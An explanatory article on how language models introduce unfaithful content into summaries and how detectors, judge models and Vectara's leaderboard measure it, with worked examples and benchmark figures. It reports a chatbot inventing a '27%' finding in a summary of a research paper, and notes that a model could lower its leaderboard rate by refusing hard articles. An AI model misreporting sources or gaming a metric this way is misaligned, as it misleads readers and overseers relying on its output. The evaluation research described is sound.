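# How language models misreport short essays, and how the faithfulness of summaries is measured

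## What does it mean to report an essay faithfully?

People commonly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise a text in a few sentences or to get an opinion of a text they have not read closely. The text being summarised or assessed is called the source. A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source states or implies. Some summaries instead credit an author with statements the author never made, leave out the reason an argument depends on, or give the essay a purpose its author did not have.

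Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes the newsletter Slow AI, describes one such failure in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026). In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. Claude's answer was that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth, who had written the paper with Kirsten Jack, knew that it contained no such figure.

*Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018) is a small qualitative study. The two researchers ran poetry workshops with two community groups, a Manchester charity for people with mental health needs and a Bristol one that works with asylum seekers and refugees. Participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. The study did not examine memory. Illingworth and Jack also state that they did not try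 to show any change in the participants' behaviour, so a measured effect of 27% would come from a different kind of research. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

Illingworth does not record whether Claude had the text of the paper or only its title. The summary misreported the paper only if Claude had the text, because a summary written from a title alone has no text to be faithful to. Illingworth adds that Claude was the top model of the time and that such inventions have since become much rarer in everyday use. But only one of the paper's authors was likely to catch this one, and Illingworth remarks that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence "feel checked".

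### How a model produces a summary

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the model takes in a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next, and puts out a continuation. After "Mary had a little", the likely continuation is "lamb". When someone asks for a summary, the prompt contains the request and the essay.

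*Autoregressive text generation*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, follows a single step. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, until it produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole summary is therefore a product with one factor for each token, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write in a form equivalent to this:

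P(summary | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The essay influences every factor because it is part of the prompt, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the prompt affects the next token. Training also influences every factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, store what it learned in both stages. The basic procedure has no separate step that compares a finished sentence with the essay, so a phrase that is common in other writing on the subject can end up in the summary. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer and may recheck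 the essay in those steps, but they generate the steps token by token in the same way.

### Faithful and factual

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. People often confuse factuality with faithfulness, because claims that a model invents are usually also false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the output is checked against established knowledge about the world, for factuality, or against the text the user supplied, for faithfulness. In its example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful.

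Essayists sometimes get dates wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and a model that gives the correct year, 1998. The correction helps a reader who only wants the date, but a reader who wants to know how careful the essayist was loses evidence without knowing it.

Conversely, a faithful summary can be false if it repeats the author's mistake. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model summaries with experts' notes on their errors, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful but false, while one that states "water is odorless" is unfaithful. A summary can be both faithful and true if it attributes the claim, as in "The author believes that water has a smell." *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of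 conversations, treats the lack of such attribution as an error in its own right, called "viewpoint distortion". The summary presents something a speaker said as an established fact, and so repeats any mistake the speaker made.

### Kinds of error

An invented claim is a statement attributed to the source that the source neither makes nor implies. Researchers call it a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave an early definition, under which a summary contains a hallucination if any stretch of its words lacks support in the document. Paraphrases do not count, nor does anything a reader could infer from the document.

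Invented claims either contradict the source or add to it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with a news article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary saying that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds to it, because nothing in the article confirms or refutes that.

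Researchers call these errors intrinsic and extrinsic but define the terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. Bang and colleagues call it intrinsic if it conflicts with the user's text or lacks support there, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. The COVID-19 sentence is therefore extrinsic under the first scheme and intrinsic under the second, so the plain words "contradiction" and "addition" are less ambiguous.

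Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues examined a BBC report on the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The report did not give the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly added that it was 2016, as did the summary by the BBC's own journalist. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are accurate and improve the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus. Bao and colleagues take a similar view and label such additions "benign". They also rightly acknowledge that the line between what a text implies and what it leaves out is not sharp, and label cases "questionable" when people may judge them differently.

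The view that a summary may add accurate information suits news better than argument. An added date helps the reader of a news summary and changes nothing else. But adding evidence to a summary of an essay, even sound evidence, changes how strong the author's case appears, and anyone assessing the essay will credit or blame the author for it.

A summary can make the remaining kinds of error without stating anything false. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission leaves out something the source's argument needs. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), a method for scoring summaries of arguments, counts missing content separately from misrepresented content. A qualification is a word or clause that limits how far or how firmly a claim holds, and a summary that drops one makes the claim stronger than the author did. Illingworth now encounters this error, such as a correlation reported as a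 cause, more often than outright invention. Reframing changes what an essay appears to argue for, or why, and it can happen even when every sentence in the summary is accurate.

### An essay about library fines

A short made-up essay shows how these errors occur together. Its author, who lives in a town with a public library, makes six claims:

1. Late fines bring in about 1% of the library's budget.
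2. Fines keep poorer families away.
3. The town pays for the library so that everyone can read.
4. A rule that keeps people away defeats that purpose.
5. Readers who lose a book should still pay for it.
6. So the library should end late fines.

Claim 6 is the conclusion, and claim 4 is the central premise. A premise is a statement that an author gives as a reason for the conclusion. Claim 5 is a qualification, because it limits the proposal to charges for lateness.

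Now suppose that a chatbot summarises the essay as a complaint about an inefficient way to raise revenue, in four claims:

- (a) Fines raise only about 1% of the budget.
- (b) Studies show that ending fines increases borrowing.
- (c) The library should end late fines.
- (d) It should stop charging for anything.

Claim (a) is faithful to claim 1. It adds the word "only", but the author would hardly object. Claim (c) is also faithful and gives the conclusion as the author stated it.

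The summary adds claim (b), about studies of borrowing. The author cites no studies and doesn't predict how many books people will borrow. Claim (b) may be factual, but the author's case does not rest on it. A reader who distrusts the studies will blame the essay for a weakness that the summary introduced.

Claim (d), that the library should stop charging for anything, contradicts claim 5. Extending the conclusion from late fines to all charges looks like a small change, but dropping a qualification can produce a claim the author rejects. That happens here because the author mentioned lost books; otherwise, (d) would only be an exaggeration.

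The summary also omits claims 2, 3, 4 and 5: the poorer families, the purpose of the library, the central premise and the charge for lost books. Its short length is only a small excuse, because half of it consists of things the author did not write.

Deleting both invented claims would not remove the reframing. The remaining sentences, that fines raise only about 1% of the budget and that the library should end them, are both accurate, and a checker who compared each with the essay would pass it. Together, though, they make a different argument, that the library should drop fines because they are hardly worth collecting. That argument would fail if fines brought in 30% of the budget. The author's argument, that fines shut out people the library exists to serve, would still hold, though the town would have to find the money elsewhere.

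### Why an argument is harder to summarise than a news report

News reports can be cut without distortion. Journalists commonly put the most important facts first and the rest in falling order of importance, so that an editor who is short of space can cut from the bottom. Suppose a newspaper reports that the town council voted seven to four on Tuesday to end late fines from January. A summary that leaves out the vote count and the day is less detailed, but the rest keeps its meaning.

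*Informal Logic*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the study of everyday reasoning, describes an argument as a set of premises, a conclusion, and an inference that leads from the premises to the conclusion. The inference seldom has its own sentence, and often only a "because" or a "so" marks it. A summary can therefore leave out the inference even if every sentence it keeps is accurate.

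A sentence's position in a text is also a poor guide to whether the argument needs it. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a 2008 newspaper opinion piece about conservative opposition to research on human embryos. In the quoted passage, the writer first concludes that the opposition is shortsighted and stubborn, then gives two reasons, that abortions take place anyway and that research on embryos that now go to waste could save lives. Cutting the end of that passage would remove the reasons, while cutting the end of the library essay would remove the conclusion.

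A report can omit some premises with less harm than others. Philosophers distinguish convergent arguments, in which each premise supports the conclusion separately, from linked ones, in which the premises work only in combination. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998), a paper from a conference on argumentation, explains that each premise in a linked argument is incomplete by itself, and that removing one leaves a gap. Claims 2, 3 and 4 of the library essay form a linked group. Without claim 2, about poorer families, nothing shows that late fines keep people away. Without claim 3, about the town's intentions, the phrase "that purpose" in claim 4 refers to nothing. Without claim 4, the reader has to work out how claims 2 and 3 are related.

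Claim 1, about the 1%, is separate from that group. It mainly addresses a worry about cost, and the case for ending fines doesn't depend on it. The faulty summary keeps claim 1 but omits the three premises that depend on each other.

A reader could probably reconstruct claim 4 from claims 2 and 3, and authors often rely on this by leaving a premise unstated. If the library essay had left out claim 4, a summary that stated it would still be faithful, because the essay implies it. A summary that filled the gap by saying fines are an inefficient source of revenue would be unfaithful. To tell the two apart, a checker has to work out how the author's reasons fit together, not just search for matching sentences.

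## How is an invented claim detected, and how reliable are the checks?

The most direct way to find an invented claim is to read the summary beside the source and mark whatever lacks support. Maynez and colleagues used this method in 2020 on five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, one from each of four language models of the time and one by the BBC's journalists. Three trained readers marked the words that the article did not support. For each model, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three readers marked.

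The journalists' summaries also contained unsupported claims in 77% of cases. In this collection, the "summary" is the article's opening sentence, which often gives names and dates that the rest of the article does not repeat. The models had learned from such pairs. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current chatbot invents things, because they describe small, early models on a task that encourages additions. But Maynez and colleagues could compare automatic scores with the readers' verdicts. Reading by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have long wanted software that gives the same verdicts.

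### Word overlap

ROUGE was the standard automatic score for summaries at the time. It compares a summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same text by a person. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe its common forms. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. The score also takes account of length, so that a summary can't do well just by containing a great many words:

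ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the library essay is "The library should end late fines". A summary that states the opposite, "The library should not end late fines", is seven words long and shares all six words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 12/13, or 0.92. An accurate paraphrase, "The library ought to scrap overdue charges", shares only "the" and "library" and scores 4/13, or 0.31. The false summary also scores higher on ROUGE-2, with 0.73 against 0.18 for the paraphrase.

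ROUGE is calculated without using the essay, so it is unsurprisingly poor at finding invented claims. Maynez and colleagues measured how well it agreed with their readers' judgments using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The versions of ROUGE they tried had correlations between 0.16 and 0.20.

### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Such a model can compare a summary directly with the source, without a reference summary. In the test by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores correlated with the readers' verdicts at 0.43, the best result of any method they tried but still far from good enough to replace the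 readers. They also warn that the score is easy to game by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

Length is one source of error, because entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and make mistakes on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document doesn't support. A good entailment model, given both texts whole, assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the summary.

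SummaC instead pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary, which makes twelve pairs here, and runs the model on each pair. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest probability, which comes from the document sentence that supports it best. The three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported one is easy to spot. The score for the whole summary is the average, 0.67.

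A single high probability can be a fluke, so Laban and colleagues also trained a version of SummaC that uses all the probabilities. On six collections of news summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it flags. A checker that passes everything scores 50%, however rare errors are, and so does one that guesses at random. A score of 74.4% is therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

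In the library example, SummaC would compare claim (b), "Studies show that ending fines increases borrowing", with each of the essay's six sentences. The essay mentions no studies, and none of its sentences entails or contradicts (b), so a good model would return "neutral" six times and (b) would score close to 0. A weaker model might wrongly give (b) a somewhat higher score for its resemblance to claim 2, that fines keep poorer families away, since families who come back may well borrow books.

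A checker that compares a summary with one source sentence at a time can miss support that is spread across several sentences of an argument. The summary sentence "Late fines defeat the library's purpose because they keep poorer families away" is faithful, but it combines claims 2, 3 and 4 of the essay, and none of them entails it alone. The checker could therefore flag this sentence even though it explains the author's reasoning.

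### Questions put to both texts

Wang and colleagues built a checker called QAGS that generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and measures how similar the answers are. In one of their examples, the summary of a rugby match report stated that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When the question was who had scored their first try, the answer was Kevin Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the report. Claim (b) in the library summary might yield the question "What increases borrowing?" The answer from the summary would be "ending fines", but the essay contains no answer.

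How well QAGS works depends heavily on the kind of summary. On summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its scores correlated with people's verdicts at 0.55, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1. On the BBC's one-sentence summaries, which depart further from the wording of the article, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13. Maynez and colleagues tried a similar method on BBC summaries and found a correlation of only 0.04.

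A question generated from a faulty summary can still have a correct answer, which partly explains the poor result. One summary in the study stated that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question asked what type of mine had collapsed. The answer was "coal" in both the article and the summary, so the check missed the nonsensical cause.

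QAGS also builds its questions around names and noun phrases. This suits a match report better than an essay, where the error may lie in a word like "only", "should" or "because".

### Atomic claims and precision

A single sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Their method splits a text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately, and compares each with a chosen body of text. The result is the text's precision:

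precision = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

The essay supports two of the library summary's four claims, (a) (about the 1%) and (c) (the conclusion). The unsupported claims are (b) (about studies) and (d) (about all charges). The summary's precision is therefore 2/4, or 50%.

Min and colleagues applied the method to biographies that models wrote from memory, checking them against Wikipedia. Human checkers put the precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58%. That figure measures accuracy from memory rather than in summarising, but the same procedure works for summaries if the claims are checked against the source text instead of Wikipedia. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also automated the procedure. Software finds relevant passages, and a second model uses them to judge whether a single atomic claim is true or false.

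For each of the three models that people had checked, the best automatic check came within two percentage points of the human total. But a total can be accurate even when verdicts on single claims are not, because wrong passes and wrong flags cancel out. ChatGPT was better at checking single claims than the smaller model tested, but most of its mistakes were passing claims that had no support.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind the score. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. These hold tolerably well for biographies, but none of them is safe for an essay:

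- Whether "only about 1%" is faithful to "about 1%" is open to some dispute.
- Claims (b) and (d) lower the score by the same amount, although (d) credits the author with a view that the author rejects.
- Essayists often set out an opponent's view before they answer it, so a checker that searches for a matching sentence can find "support" for the opposite of what the author thinks.

Min and colleagues advise against using the score on nuanced or debatable material. The score also depends on how finely the software splits a sentence. If it divides (b) into "studies have examined the effect of ending fines" and "ending fines increases borrowing", precision falls from 2/4 to 2/5, even though the summary hasn't changed.

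### Trained detectors and judge models

The company Vectara trained a small model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), solely to detect unfaithful summaries. HHEM takes a source and a summary and returns a score from 0 to 1, where a score under 0.5 counts as unfaithful. Vectara's public leaderboard ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of their summaries that HHEM flags.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model given the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported content. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but it is usually much larger than a detector such as HHEM, so it costs more to run.

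A team mostly from Vectara compared both kinds of checker on four collections of summaries with human labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report these balanced accuracies for checkers that received each summary whole:

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
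| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

The summaries in AggreFact come from systems that predate ChatGPT. Those in RAGTruth come from early chat models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and those in TofuEval are of meetings. The judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may well do better.

HHEM's score on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when the researchers first split each summary into separate claims. Apparently, HHEM has more trouble detecting an invented claim when the rest of the summary is faithful. Splitting made little difference to the scores of the two judge models.

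### Why the scores on FaithBench are so low

Bao and colleagues deliberately built FaithBench from difficult cases. They started from Vectara's leaderboard, which already held many models' summaries of the same passages, and ran five checkers on the summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They kept the passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. Most passages are a few hundred words or less, about as long as a short essay.

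Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, then marked every suspicious stretch of text and gave it a label. Clear errors are "unwanted", as when the source says that the Earth "was believed flat" and the summary says "The Earth was flat". One "questionable" case is a summary that describes a train as "almost 3 hours" late when the source gives the delay as two hours and 45 minutes. A "benign" case is a summary that describes a university's student body as diverse, based on figures in the source on where the students come from.

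The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, reached a balanced accuracy of 58% when "unwanted" and "questionable" were both counted as errors. HHEM-2.1-Open reached 51%.

Selecting summaries on which the checkers disagree lowers their measured accuracy. When five checkers split three to two over a summary, either 60% or 40% of them are right. Their average accuracy on a collection of such summaries will therefore be near 50%, even if they are nearly always right elsewhere. Suppose that the checkers agree on 900 out of 1,000 ordinary summaries and are right about all of them, and that they are right half the time about the other 100. Their accuracy is then 95% overall but 50% on the 100 disputed summaries. The selection also affects the figures for the models that wrote the summaries. Experts found unwanted content in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries and 74% of Command R's, but Bao and colleagues caution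 that such figures hold only for hard cases.

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 58% even though it was not one of the five checkers that picked the cases, so selection isn't the whole explanation. The experts had trouble too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first, independent round. After discussion it rose to 0.75 for the clear verdicts, but it was 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category.

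### A judge that sees other summaries of the same text

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method in which a judge model sees other models' summaries of an article, with errors marked by people, before it assesses a new one. Summaries of the same article may well go wrong in the same places, so the marked errors can show the judge where to look. The prompt also contains the article, the labels people chose for the errors and the relevant parts of the article. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the researchers could show the judge nine of them with labels and ask it to assess the tenth.

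With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (87%). These figures exclude the "benign" and "questionable" summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as errors too, accuracy still rose, from 65.2% to 77.6%. Most of the judge's remaining mistakes were passing summaries it should have flagged.

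FaithJudge can detect small changes in meaning. On a poster, Tamber and colleagues show a news report about a Chinese plant that makes paraxylene, "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical". Grok 3's summary called the chemical "carcinogenic", and FaithJudge flagged the change in certainty. It also flagged the summary for stating that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, when the news report stated only that there were no reports of any.

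FaithJudge put the hallucination rates of twelve models between 7.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 28.4%, for the small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's rate was 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 16.1%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates combine summarization with two other tasks, answering questions and describing businesses from structured data. For summaries alone, the rate depends heavily on the articles. FaithJudge flagged 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of FaithBench articles (29 of 72) but only 10% of its summaries of RAGTruth articles (15 of 150).

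Tamber and colleagues compared how FaithJudge and HHEM rank the ten models in FaithBench. With all three kinds of error counted, the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the ranking based on the experts' labels, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. Some of the difference may come from the articles, because the HHEM leaderboard also includes the easy ones. Still, a gap of a few places on that leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

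The measured hallucination rate depends even more on the checker. Tamber and colleagues had three judge models apply the FaithJudge method to the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the checker is named.

FaithJudge is a method for comparing models. It can't check a summary of an essay that a reader has just found, because it needs other summaries of the same text that people have already labelled.

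### Additions that happen to be true

Judge models bring their own knowledge to the task, which makes it hard for them to detect claims that are true but missing from the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, took correct summaries of news reports and inserted a short description after a name. In one summary, "Belfast" became either "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "Belfast, a city in America", which is false. The collection contained 1,336 summaries, including some left unchanged. The judge had to decide separately whether each summary was faithful to the report and whether it was factually true.

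GPT-4o classified 95% of the false additions correctly but only 41% of the true ones. Random guessing among the three categories would give about 33%. Calling the summary faithful was a worse mistake than taking a true addition for a false one, because it meant GPT-4o had missed the addition.

Instructing GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy on the true additions to only 22%. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the errors it made under that instruction. In 19 of them, GPT-4o classified the summary as faithful because it either relied on information from outside the report or treated the added words as part of the report. In one case, the added phrase described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o's written reasoning described the phrase as factual but irrelevant, yet GPT-4o still classified the summary as faithful.

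A larger model did not necessarily do better. Among the open Qwen2.5 models, the one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got 41% of the true additions right, while the one with 72 billion got 18%. Letting GPT-4o, as the judge, look up evidence for each claim in the report and in a separate store of facts raised its score only to 48%.

The test is artificial because software inserted every addition in the same grammatical form, and few readers would mind being told where Belfast is. Missing an added fact does more harm in a summary of an argument, where readers can mistake it for the author's own evidence. If libraries that ended fines did lend more books afterwards, a judge model that has learned this is more likely to accept claim (b).

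### When the human label is wrong

Accuracy figures for checkers assume that the human labels are correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* with two newer judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two older collections of news summaries: 235 that Wang and colleagues had paid online workers to label, and the 1,600 in SummEval, which experts had labelled. Each judge had to give a reason and quote any invented words it found. When the two judges and the label did not all agree, two people re-examined the case, up to 100 cases per collection.

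Both judges disagreed with the label in 84 of these cases. The people who re-examined them sided with the judges in 15 of 21 cases from the first collection (71%) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87%). When only one judge disagreed with the label, the re-examiners sided with Gemini in 26 of 35 cases but with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of 22. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on the first collection rose from 88% to 96%.

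The re-examiners agreed with the judges much more often when the judges had flagged a summary than when they had passed it. They agreed in 43 of 44 cases where both judges had flagged an error missing from the original labels, but in only 27 of 40 where both had passed a summary originally labelled unfaithful.

The design favours the models in several ways. The two re-examiners were authors of the study, and they saw the judges' reasons before deciding. If they could not agree, the case went to a vote that included the judge models. They re-examined only disputed cases, so any errors that the labels and both judges missed remain. But each flag quotes the exact words at issue, which anyone can compare with the article, so the persuasiveness of the judges' reasons probably does not by itself explain the result of 43 out of 44.

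Some of the mistakes that researchers have counted against checkers are therefore likely to be mistakes in the labels. That may also be true of FaithBench, where Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels. If someone asks a second chatbot to check a summary and both models flag the same phrase as unsupported, it probably is, but the summary may still contain an error if neither model flags anything.

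### Supported claims and the wrong argument

Even when a check correctly passes a summary, it covers only the claims that the summary makes. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It reports that Mary was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, but it doesn't explain how she regained her place and became queen.

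Deleting the two invented claims from the library summary raises its precision from 50% to 100%, even though it still omits the author's reasons. Measuring omissions requires a separate score, coverage.

Coverage would not catch every such failure either, because a summary can also connect accurate claims wrongly. One example is the sentence "The library should end late fines because they bring in only about 1% of its budget". Both claims are in the essay, but the author neither wrote nor implied that the second is a reason for the first, so the word "because" gives the author a different argument. If a checker splits the sentence into these two atomic claims, it will find both in the essay. An entailment model given the whole sentence might flag it, but it might equally flag the faithful sentence about poorer families, since no single line of the essay entails that one either.

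## How often do models add claims when they summarise?

Vectara, the company that trained the detector HHEM, has published a leaderboard of hallucination rates for more than 100 language models. The rates depend heavily on the texts being summarised. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 was as low as 1.4% on the articles that Vectara used until the autumn of 2025, and over 10% on the ones that replaced them.

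### How the leaderboard works

Vectara follows the same steps for every model:

1. It gives the model an article from a private collection, with a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary that uses only the passage, without inference or outside knowledge. The summary must keep the tone of the passage and stay within 20% of its length. A model that cannot summarise the text should reply with a set sentence of refusal.
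2. HHEM checks the summary against the article and either passes or flags it.
3. Vectara then works out the share of summaries that HHEM flagged:

hallucination rate = flagged summaries ÷ articles that the model summarised

Refusals don't count in this fraction, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the hardest articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an "answer rate", and its chart of the best 25 models leaves out any that summarised fewer than 95% of the articles. Refusals can still distort the rate of a model that meets this cutoff. If a model summarises 95 articles out of 100 and HHEM flags five of the summaries, its rate is 5.3%. If HHEM would also have flagged summaries of the five refused articles, the rate on all 100 would have been 10%.

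Vectara's ban on inference is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness. A summary that included a premise the author left unstated would be faithful but break the rule, and HHEM might or might not flag it.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the current leaderboard ends by offering both to customers. Vectara has also entered its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth in August 2025. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but the company chooses the articles, the prompt and the detector, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the articles are now private.

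### Old articles and new ones

Until the autumn of 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 documents that no model refused to summarise. In the August 2025 edition, five models scored under 1%. The best, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, scored 0.6%, or five flagged summaries, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.7%, or six. A difference of one summary can't show which model is better, and Vectara gave the closeness of the top scores as a reason for changing the test.

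In November 2025, Vectara introduced a collection of over 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. With so many articles, chance alone moves a rate of 10% by less than one percentage point either way. Most models did much worse than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Google's then newly released Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%.

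Three models that appear in both sets of results show how much the order changed:

| Model | Short documents, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

At its best setting, GPT-5 had half Flash-Lite's rate on the short documents, but on the new articles its rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's. Someone choosing between them to summarise short texts would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two editions.

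Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that the rate was generally higher for longer articles. It also labelled 3,792 articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high, and rates were consistently higher for the complex ones. Its examples are a first-person article about living with panic attacks, for low complexity, and a page from a technical manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how a device starts up, for high complexity.

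A short essay in plain English looks much more like the article on panic attacks, so a model's overall rate probably overstates how often HHEM would flag its summaries of such essays. This is only a guess, because an essay can make a complicated argument in simple words, and none of Vectara's ten subject categories is opinion or argument.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents little. Vectara's checker, HHEM, flagged 1.5% of GPT-4o's summaries of short documents, while Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge method flagged 10% of its summaries of articles from the RAGTruth collection. The two tests used different texts as well as different checkers, and HHEM is known to miss errors.

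A low rate may also partly reflect copying from the source. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) grouped summarising methods by how much they reworded the source. The groups that reworded more tended to score lower on SummaC, which checks entailment sentence by sentence. Rewording may cause real errors, or SummaC may be worse at matching reworded claims to the source. If HHEM has the same weakness, a model that copies and joins phrases from the article has an advantage on the leaderboard. That might help explain why a small model can beat much larger ones, but Vectara has not reported testing this.

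### Longer summaries have more room for error

A hallucination rate counts a summary with one invented claim and a summary with six in the same way. A longer summary therefore has a higher chance of failing, even if the model is no less careful with each claim. If every claim has the same probability p of being invented, and the claims are independent of each other, then for a summary of n claims:

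P(at least one invented claim) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 1% chance of being invented, about 3% of three-claim summaries contain an invention (1 − 0.99³), as do about 10% of ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 26% of thirty-claim summaries. Two models with the same rate of invention per claim could therefore be as far apart on the leaderboard as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5, just because one writes more.

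The same arithmetic could explain part of the effect of article length. Vectara caps summaries at 20% of the source's length, which allows 120 words for a 600-word essay and 4,000 for a 20,000-word report. Few models will write 4,000 words when the prompt asks for something concise, but summaries of long articles can still be longer than summaries of short ones.

Real errors are not independent, because a model that mistakes who is speaking in an article may get several claims wrong as a result. Suppose 1% of claims are invented, but always in groups of five. Then 100 summaries of ten claims each would contain ten invented claims in just two summaries, and the hallucination rate would be 2% instead of 10%. The formula shows roughly how much length can affect the rate, but it shouldn't be used to correct one model's rate for comparison with another's.

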